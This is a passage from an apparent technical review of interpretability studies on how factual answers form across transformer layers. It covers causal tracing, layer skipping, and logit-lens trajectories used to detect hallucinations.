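late share = (tokens that first enter the top ten at the last layer) / (tokens in the top ten at the last layer)

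Gao could split the "final / never" row even without new answers, by checking each tracked token's rank at the output. This would separate tokens that appear only at the last layer from those that never appear, though many would still be function words.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) had already separated the questions that models answered correctly from those they got wrong. For the vast majority of the correctly answered questions, the answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one feedforward network's output. This threshold is much looser than the top ten, since 1% of a 32,000-token vocabulary is 320 tokens. The ranking also comes from a single component's output instead of the whole residual stream.

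The closest existing check is on Pythia-6.9B, the model with Gao's highest share. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the first token of the model's correct answers ranked first from about layer 15 of 32 for one-token answers and about layer 25 for longer ones. Ranking first is stricter than ranking in the top ten, so these facts were readable well before the last layer. The paper used different prompts and a different lens from Gao's, so the exact layers might change under Gao's setup. But the result makes it unlikely that 93.4% of the facts Pythia can state appear only at the last layer.

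Facts might still appear abruptly at an earlier layer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tracked the internal states of four models as they answered short factual questions. The states contained only a weak trace of the answer for the first half to two-thirds of the network, and then the answer appeared at a single layer.

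## What interventions show about factual recall

An answer can appear suddenly in a readout because the model has just moved it there from another token position. In "Beats Music is owned by", researchers track the probability of *Apple* across layers at the last token, *by*. The model may have looked up the company's owner many layers earlier, while processing *Music*, and a readout at *by* would not show it.

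A model retrieves a fact when it computes something from which it can produce the answer. It promotes the answer's token when it raises that token's logit at the position where it will write the answer. Trajectories show only promotion, so to find retrieval, researchers change the model's internal vectors during a run and check whether the model still gives the answer.

### Damaging the subject and restoring it

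Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They ran the 48-layer GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts *Seattle*. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", which usually ruins the prediction. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one internal vector, at one layer and one position, to its value from the first run. The effect of that vector is

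indirect effect = P(answer | noise, vector restored) − P(answer | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the top layers also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its output from them. At the subject, restoring the feedforward networks' outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's outputs recovered only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

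The noise hides which building the sentence is about, so restoring any vector that identifies the Space Needle should help recover the answer, even if the vector contains nothing about Seattle. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this objection by restoring a vector at the subject while holding the later feedforward networks at that position to their outputs from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The middle feedforward networks must therefore add something that the answer depends on. Meng and colleagues proposed that these networks recall properties of the subject, and that attention in high layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

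### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this transfer in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

The first experiment blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens, over a window of nine neighboring layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first and information about the subject later.

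To see what the model has computed about the subject by then, Geva and colleagues took the 50 top-ranked tokens in the readout at the subject's last token. Leaving out common words, they measured the share that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, a process they call enrichment. For "Iron Man", the readout at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included *Marvel*, *Ultron* and *Stark*. Enrichment depends mostly on the early feedforward networks. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive ones to zero at this position lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

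The last step is extraction. Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to the vector that attention adds at the last position, and checked whether the model's final answer ranked first. In GPT-2 XL, it did in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. They then repeated the test with some positions blocked.

| What the last position could attend to | Prompts with an extraction |
|---|---|
| Every position | 68.2% |
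| Only itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |

The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's readout when attention extracted it. Attention therefore selects one attribute among many, such as the owner of Beats Music rather than its founder, instead of simply copying the top-ranked token.

On this account, a late rise at the last position marks the third step, and the first step may have ended long before. But the upper layers may also do some of the lookup. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights link the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. For almost a third of the prompts, no attention layer ranked the answer first, so the account also leaves out many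 facts.

### How early the subject is ready

Models newer than GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also finish processing the subject in early layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each, all with one-token answers that the model got right. They froze the subject, such as *Angela Merkel* in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", by copying its vectors from one layer into every higher layer. They then looked for the earliest layer at which they could freeze it and still get the answer *German*.

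| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Earliest layer at which the subject can be frozen, on average | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Answers lost if another subject's vectors replace it above that layer | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Facts with an alternative set of sufficient layers | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the alternative set ends, on average | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The second and third rows together show that the subject needs no more processing after the first few layers, but that the rest of the model has not yet used it. The answer rises much later. In Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the first model, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that one-token factual answers first became the top-ranked token at about layer 20. The two studies used different prompts, so the 15-layer gap is approximate, but it is too large for the prompts alone to explain.

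Hochman and colleagues conclude that the attribute is fully available once the subject can be frozen, but their test doesn't establish this. It shows when the subject's vectors no longer need updating, which may be earlier than when the model retrieves the fact. If the frozen vectors only identified Angela Merkel, and an attention head at layer 18 looked up her language, the model would still answer *German* and the test would still give layer 5. The procedure even allows for prompts where freezing the bare embedding is enough, and in those the lookup must happen elsewhere. The attention heads that Geva and colleagues found make a later lookup a real possibility.

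The alternative sets of layers revise the older account more. To find a set of layers that is enough to produce an answer, Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. The sets usually contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts a second, deeper set also worked. They call the view that specific feedforward layers store specific facts "simplistic and misleading", but caution that a model may never use the deeper sets in an ordinary run.

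This redundancy may explain why the best layers to edit often differ from the ones that tracing identifies, a finding by Hase and others that Hochman and colleagues recount. Meng and colleagues had earlier changed the weights of a single feedforward layer so that GPT-2 XL would place the Space Needle in Paris, and treated the success of such edits as support for their theory of where facts are stored. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works wherever it changes a step the answer needs, whether or not the fact is stored there.

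Later work supports the two sites found by causal tracing more than it supports the idea of a single storage layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in all four models it tested, including diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The early site, at the subject's last token, relied mainly on feedforward networks, while the late site, at the answer's position, relied mainly on attention. Two of the models, Qwen and the Qwen-based Dream, also used some attention in the early layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a larger departure from this pattern in Qwen-type models, where attention mattered more than feedforward networks for recall.

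Within the early site, the layers seem to work as a group. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) damaged the subject in a diffusion model's input, then restored parts of the model. Restoring attention at layer 0 together with the feedforward networks of layers 1 to 8 scored 0.94 on the study's measure of recovery, compared with 0.78 for the networks alone and 0.24 for the attention alone. But when the study removed one layer at a time, no feedforward network had an effect above about 0.03. The subject also had a second peak at layers 18 to 25, which the study interprets as passing the information on rather than retrieving it again.

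### Memorized phrases

The last word of an idiom is a useful test case because a model can predict it with near certainty but may need the whole phrase to do so. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, collected 814 English idioms such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They removed short idioms and those whose last word several models could guess from a fragment, such as "boys will be boys". They counted a remaining idiom as memorized if the model completed it correctly. GPT-2 medium had memorized 364 idioms and GPT-2 large had memorized 392.

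Haviv and colleagues followed the rank and probability of the model's predicted word through the layers for memorized idioms, idioms that the model got wrong, and short passages from Wikipedia. Memorized words went through two phases, which they call candidate promotion and confidence boosting. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the word rose in rank toward first place until about layer 20, while its probability stayed below 0.1. Its probability then rose sharply to more than 0.6 over the remaining layers. The other predictions showed the two phases less clearly and ended at a probability of about 0.2.

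Some of the contrast comes from those end points, since a curve that ends at 0.2 can't rise as steeply as one that ends at 0.6. The average ranks can also mislead. In GPT-2 medium, memorized words started at an average rank of about 6,000, compared with 3,000 for the other predictions, which suggests that memorized words start further behind. But 55% of the memorized idioms fell in a cluster that started at a low rank, so a minority with very high ranks must account for much of the average.

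In these curves, a memorized phrase resembles a fact more than an easy token. Its last word gains most of its probability late, even though the model gives it a higher final probability than it gives words in ordinary text, so a high final probability doesn't imply an early rise. This result covers only phrases that require the whole prompt, because Haviv and colleagues removed those with shortcuts.

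Haviv and colleagues repeated the measurement in GPT-2 medium on 786 facts that the model completed correctly, and found the same two phases. The answer's probability began to climb quickly at about layer 16 of 24, once the answer ranked near the top, but fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. They attribute the fall to prompts with several good continuations, which they found in 82 of 100 cases they checked by hand. Their readout also omits the final normalization, which may have inflated the earlier values. DoLa's illustration of *Olympia* suggests that factual tokens would instead gain probability at the very end.

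Haviv and colleagues describe memorized words as retrieved in the early layers, while Chuang and colleagues describe factual tokens as changing in the upper layers. Both descriptions can fit the same curve. If a word nears first place by layer 20 with a probability below 0.1, its rank suggests early retrieval, but JSD shows a late change because most of the probability has yet to shift.

An intervention by Haviv and colleagues supports the division into two phases. They took 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorized and zeroed all but the ten strongest components of each feedforward network's output, in up to three consecutive layers at a time. Intervening at the first layer changed every prediction. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers, and intervening in the upper layers rarely changed the predicted word. It could still lower the word's probability, by up to 33% in the middle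 and upper layers.

### Removing the upper layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran similar tests on much larger models. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten math problems, and measured how much each later layer's addition to the residual stream changed. These additions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, and much less when it was in the second half. Apart from a few layers at the top, skipping a second-half layer also had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, but the second-half layers mattered as much as the others for predicting the next token.

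At about the same depth, the logit lens's predictions began to match the final output, in both KL divergence and the top five tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the distribution for the current token, using information already in the residual stream. They also replaced the vectors of individual prompt tokens with an uninformative average in Llama 3.1 8B. In their two examples, an arithmetic problem and a two-step factual question, replacing the vectors in the second half had little effect. By then, the last position apparently already contained the information it required from the earlier tokens.

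*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms this limited use of depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for long reasoning. It measures depth partly with the logit lens and calls for better-validated measures.

These results fit the idea that late layers only adjust confidence, but they don't establish it. Suppose an attention head in the second half of the model retrieves the owner of Beats Music and adds *Apple* directly to the prediction. No later layer or token has to use that addition, so it would look like refinement in the skipping test. A layer can also change the answer without adding knowledge. If *Seattle* leads *Olympia* by half a logit, a late adjustment of one logit in favor of *Olympia* puts *Olympia* ahead.

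If one late layer held most facts, removing it should eliminate most of a model's accuracy on factual questions. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed each layer in turn in four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On TriviaQA, the largest drop in accuracy was between 10% and 30%. That range presumably leaves out the first layers, because the models couldn't write coherent text without them. On math problems, removing a critical layer cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. The critical layers were 15 and 18 in Llama and 23 in Qwen, which has 28 layers. So an upper layer can be essential, but for these models the clearest cases are in math.

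Other layer-removal studies agree that removing some layers hurts math performance, but they differ on which layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found sharp losses on math problems after removing middle or deep layers of Qwen and LLaMA models. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing some deep Llama layers had little effect, while removing certain other layers, at depths that varied by model, sharply reduced math and coding performance. The redundancy in Hochman and colleagues' results could also explain a small loss after removing one layer, so such a loss doesn't show that the layer contributes nothing to recall.

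Removing several neighboring layers gets around some of this redundancy. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, zeroed the feedforward networks in windows of seven layers and measured the fall in each token's log-probability:

δ(x) = log p_normal(x) − log p_zeroed(x)

They chose the window using TriviaQA questions that the model could answer. Removing layers harmed the answers most at layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. With the chosen window removed, δ was high for answers, names and numbers but close to zero for function words. In a comparison of components, removing the feedforward networks lowered the answers' log-probability by 9.6 on average (a roughly 15,000-fold fall in probability if the logarithms are natural), while removing attention lowered it by 3.9.

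This is the most direct causal evidence that factual and easy tokens depend on different computation. It places the factual computation mostly in the middle of the network, since in all three models removing a lower window did more damage than removing the topmost one. But the search began at layer 8, so it couldn't detect the early processing of the subject that Hochman and colleagues measured. Ryu and colleagues also removed the networks without separating the subject's position from the answer's, so a large δ could mean that the model failed to retrieve the fact or failed to promote the answer. Their four categories leave out ordinary nouns and verbs, so the contrast may again reflect how hard a word is to predict rather than whether it states a fact.

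## Late rises in wrong answers

DoLa, END and similar methods favor tokens that gain probability in the later layers, on the theory that those layers add facts. Other researchers treat late change as a sign of error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026), for example, compares how each layer changes the next-token distribution with how the previous layer changed it, and skips layers that sharply reverse the previous change. Late-rising tokens could be both more often factual and more often wrong than other tokens. But when two candidate tokens compete for one position, a rule can't both raise and lower the late-rising token's score.

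### Wrong words in image descriptions

Much of the evidence against late change comes from models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5 converts an image into vectors and passes these and the user's text to a 32-layer language model. In *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 for detailed image descriptions and measured each token's probability at every layer.

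Their main example covers 18 tokens from one description. The tokens' probabilities all stayed near zero until about layer 20, then jumped. Punctuation, words copied from the prompt (*image*) and words for obvious features held steady afterward. Other tokens, such as *boy*, *standing* and *appear*, kept changing, and the model's final choice became the most probable only after another jump near the output. This second group also included *in* and *he*, so the two groups don't correspond to function words and content words.

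The researchers then plotted words that didn't match the image. *Water*, *ahead*, *red* and *dog* mostly had no advantage until the last layers, where they overtook the correct words, *camera*, *behind*, *black* and *sheep*. This is the reverse of DoLa's illustration, in which the right answer, *Olympia*, rises late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *black* falls from 0.60 at a middle layer to 0.30 at the output, while *red* rises from 0.05 to 0.40. DoLa's output-to-middle-layer ratios would be 0.5 for *black* and 8 for *red*, so *red* would get about 94% of the new probability.

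In *MLLM can see?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built DeCo, a method that adds an earlier layer's logits to the final layer's, whereas DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's. The table shows the percentage of image descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, so lower is better.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | DeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
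| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 48.4 | 41.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 47.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0 | 46.8 | 42.2 |

DeCo helped all four models, while DoLa helped only one. But on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, both methods improved all four. As with END and DeLTa, the scores don't show which kind of trajectory the right answer follows.

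The evidence for DeCo also comes from a selected sample. Wang, Chen and colleagues took objects that LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly mentioned in descriptions of 500 images and kept the cases where a correct word was also among the likely candidates. The correct word was ahead mostly in layers 20 to 28. But because the sample contains only errors, every late change in it from a correct word to another word was harmful, and late changes that corrected a mistake were excluded.

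Late changes also happen when the model is right. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs*, found that the leading token often changed in the final two layers in both correct and incorrect outputs. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) similarly found that when images were paired with conflicting text, abrupt changes came at similar depths in right and wrong cases, but in different directions. The prediction moved toward the text in 85% of the wrong cases, and moved toward the image or stayed put in 89% of the correct ones.

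Late layers may add general knowledge both when it is right and when it is wrong, which would explain these results. General knowledge supplies the right answer to a question about a Nobel Prize, but it suggests *red* when a model describes a picture of a black apple. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that 91% of the wrong words were also among the model's likely candidates without the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider their pattern specific to models with image input. When they asked a language model a text-only question about an award, its predictions for names and dates kept changing up to the output, while those for function words barely changed, as in DoLa's heat map.

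### LayerLens and the word that came next

In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) looked for signs of error in ordinary text. Rathi ran Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) and GPT-2 on 2,500 sentences of news, science, children's stories, tweets and code. At each position, Rathi used the logit lens to find the rank of the actual next word.

In Qwen3, conjunctions reached a stable rank at layer 21.9 on average and proper nouns at layer 27.9, a gap that Rathi gives as 5.9 layers. "Stable" means exactly the same rank for five layers in a row, and a word that never meets this condition is assigned the last layer. A word ranked first can easily keep its rank, while a word ranked around 3,000th will probably move a little at every layer. The measure therefore partly reflects how often the model predicts each kind of word. When the actual word was a verb, it did not rank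 first at any layer in 81% of cases, compared with 33% for determiners.

Rathi's main finding concerns cases where the actual next word in the text ranked poorly until the final quarter of the layers and then rose sharply. In 86.1% of these cases, the model's prediction was wrong because it ranked another word first. For example, if the text says "She put the book on the shelf" and *shelf* climbs from 5,000th place to 40th in the last layers while *table* leads throughout, Rathi's method counts a late rise and an error. The figure therefore shows that words which start far behind usually don't reach first place, but not that the model's own late-rising choices are usually wrong.

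"Wrong" here mostly means different from the text, and *table* isn't a false statement. Rathi tried to allow for this by accepting synonyms from WordNet (a dictionary database) and words with similar embeddings. But *table* and *shelf* aren't synonyms, and the embedding test was unreliable because opposites came out more similar than synonyms on the pairs Rathi used to calibrate it.

Rathi also doesn't give the same rate for other words, so the 86.1% has no direct comparison. Across the whole corpus, about 40% of the actual next words ranked first at some layer, so by exact matching the model was wrong at least about 60% of the time. Among late risers, 27.8% ranked first at some layer, which is worse than average, but by much less than the 86.1% alone would imply.

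Rathi combined three features of each trajectory into an uncertainty score: how steadily the word rose, how early it entered the top 100, and how long it stayed in the top ten. To test the score, Rathi used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one:

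AUROC = P(U_wrong > U_right) + ½ P(U_wrong = U_right)

A random score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. If two wrong predictions have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones have scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong prediction has the higher score in three of the four pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The trajectory score reached 0.815, against 0.778 for the output probability. However, the trajectory score has an unfair advantage because it follows the word that actually came next. If that word stays in the top ten for many layers, it is likely to finish first, which makes the prediction correct. The feature that measures how long the word stays in the top ten had by far the largest weight, 0.861. New text has no reference word, so Rathi's score would have to follow the model's own choice, which always finishes first under greedy decoding.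 Where the output probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, it also predicted errors much better than the trajectory score, by 0.837 to 0.601.

Rathi argues that output probability can't detect late risers, but in the project's own results, late risers had an average output probability of 0.035, compared with 0.166 for words that rose early and smoothly.

### Classifiers trained on trajectories

In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) trained a classifier on the whole trajectory instead of a few hand-picked features. They gave six models 6,084 statements on six subjects and told them to answer only *True* or *False*. At each layer, they recorded the logits of *True*, *Yes*, *Correct*, *False*, *No* and *Incorrect*, averaging over different spellings of each word. The classifier, a small neural network, used these values to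 predict whether the statement was true. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

The comparison method, SAPLMA, trains the same kind of network on the full vector from a single layer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Model's own answer | Full vector | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9 | 86.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90.7 |
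| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7 | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1 | 90.8 | 89.9 |

Six numbers per layer worked almost as well as vectors containing thousands of numbers. The trajectories improved on the models' own answers by 23 points for the smallest model, whose own accuracy was at chance level, but by only about one point for the three most accurate models.

The classifier doesn't seem to rely on a late rise, since for Llama 3.1 8B it used only layers 0 to 20 of 32. In Llama 3.2 3B, right and wrong answers differed mainly in the gap between *True* and *False*, which was wide when the model was right and narrow when it was wrong. *True* also tended to rise earlier than *False*, whether or not the statement was true, so the model's answer tends to rise late when it correctly rejects a false statement.

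In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the entropy of readouts from the attention output, the feedforward output and the residual stream at every layer. On four question-answering datasets, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B ranged from 0.89 to 0.94. A similar classifier based on each layer's JSD from the final output, the measure in DoLa's heat map, scored 0.76 to 0.89. Adding JSD to the entropies improved the average AUROC by less than 0.001.

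So change across the whole distribution carries information about errors, but entropy already captures most of it. The most informative depth varied by model and dataset. It was near the final layer for TriviaQA, but in the early or middle layers for some tasks that supply a passage. Yang and colleagues also fed the models finished answers instead of having them generate their own, so the classifier may partly detect how a model processes a wrong answer it is given.

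### Right answers that later layers overturn

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, had already found that later layers can make predictions worse. They gave 11 models classification tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, with up to 40 solved examples in the prompt. The examples' labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others. They measured accuracy at each layer with the logit lens.

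In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were correct or wrong. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracy curves separated at layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with wrong ones. Zeroing everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% with wrong examples, but lowered it from 65.5% to 64.0% with correct ones.

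Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to late attention heads that copy labels from similar examples. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels by 39% on average. The late change is partly copying, so the answer is a kind of easy token. Whether copying helps depends on the examples. These errors are also weak evidence about factual recall, because a model that continues a pattern of swapped labels is following its prompt.

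Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied factual errors more directly by looking for facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. The model could complete "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with *mathematics*, but when they asked it a question about his professional field, it replied that this was not clear.

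Whether wrong answers appeared late depended on the lens. Under the logit lens, they became visible only in the last two layers, while correct answers became visible well before the end. Under the tuned lens, correct answers jumped at about layer 20, but wrong answers were visible earlier. In the Barrow example, the wrong answer was visible from the first layer.

Some of these wrong answers may appear early only because they start with easy tokens. In a sample of about 200 errors, Jiang and colleagues judged only about half to be wrong names or other wrong entities. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies, which can start with a common word like *not*, and the tuned lens favors common words in early layers.

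A classifier that combined the curves from both lenses was right 88% of the time. Jiang and colleagues don't report what share of their test cases were errors, so it's hard to tell how much better this is than always guessing the more common outcome. They also split the curves into training and test sets at random, so different wordings of the same fact could appear in both. They didn't test how well the output probability alone would do.

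Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used multiple-choice questions so that every answer was a single label, which removed the differences in word type. They applied the tuned lens to five models on 11 datasets. The probability of the model's chosen label rose abruptly at the same layers whether the label was right or wrong, though it ended lower when the label was wrong.

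Wrong answers settled slightly later than correct ones. Kim and colleagues correlated the settling layer with whether the answer was wrong, for each model and dataset, with and without a supporting passage where the dataset had one. Of the 85 correlations, 81 are positive, but only 27 exceed 0.3, and the highest is 0.48. This is the cleanest evidence here that late settling is associated with error, because it compares tokens of the same kind. The association may still reflect difficulty, since hard questions could make a model both settle later and be wrong more often.

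Some wrong answers form early and stay. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that most of an audio model's wrong answers emerged at about the same depth as its correct ones and never changed afterward.

### Late, factual and wrong

Difficulty could explain why late-rising tokens are more often factual and also more often wrong. Names and dates are harder to predict than function words, and hard predictions tend to resolve later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 800 easy tokens and 200 factual ones, and that 10% of the easy tokens and 70% of the factual ones rise late. The model gets 5% of the easy tokens and 30% of the factual ones wrong, regardless of when they rise.

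| Tokens | Rise late | Wrong among late | Rise early | Wrong among early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| Factual | 140 | 42 (30%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| All | 220 | 46 (21%) | 780 | 54 (7%) |

Overall, late tokens are three times as likely to be wrong as early tokens, and 64% of them are factual, compared with 8% of early tokens. A detector that flags every late token would have an AUROC of 0.63. But it could not tell a right name from a wrong one, because among factual tokens, late ones are no more likely to be wrong than early ones. The same is true among non-factual tokens.

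To find out whether real models behave like this, researchers would need to compare the error rates of late-rising and early-rising tokens within each kind of token, ideally among tokens with similar output probabilities. They would have to follow the token the model chose and check whether the resulting statement is true, instead of comparing it with a reference text. Ryu and colleagues made a similar comparison using a different measure, each token's dependence on the middle feedforward networks. This dependence was higher on average for correct factual tokens than for hallucinated ones, but it was still high for the hallucinated ones, and it doesn't show when a token's probability rises.

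The overall error rate matters too. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, as in Yang and colleagues' balanced datasets, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, the share drops to 17%:

P(wrong | flagged) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The AUROC would be the same in both cases.

Choosing between two candidate tokens also requires knowing how often later layers turn a wrong prediction into a right one, and how often they do the reverse. If they correct 60 predictions in 1,000 and spoil 20, using the middle layer's predictions instead would mean 40 fewer correct answers. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured both rates between neighboring layers, in models that fill in masked words. In the later layers, corrections increased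 more than new errors did. Measuring these rates for names and dates in ordinary language models, separately from function words, would show whether a late switch from *Seattle* to *Olympia* is more likely to be a correction than a mistake.
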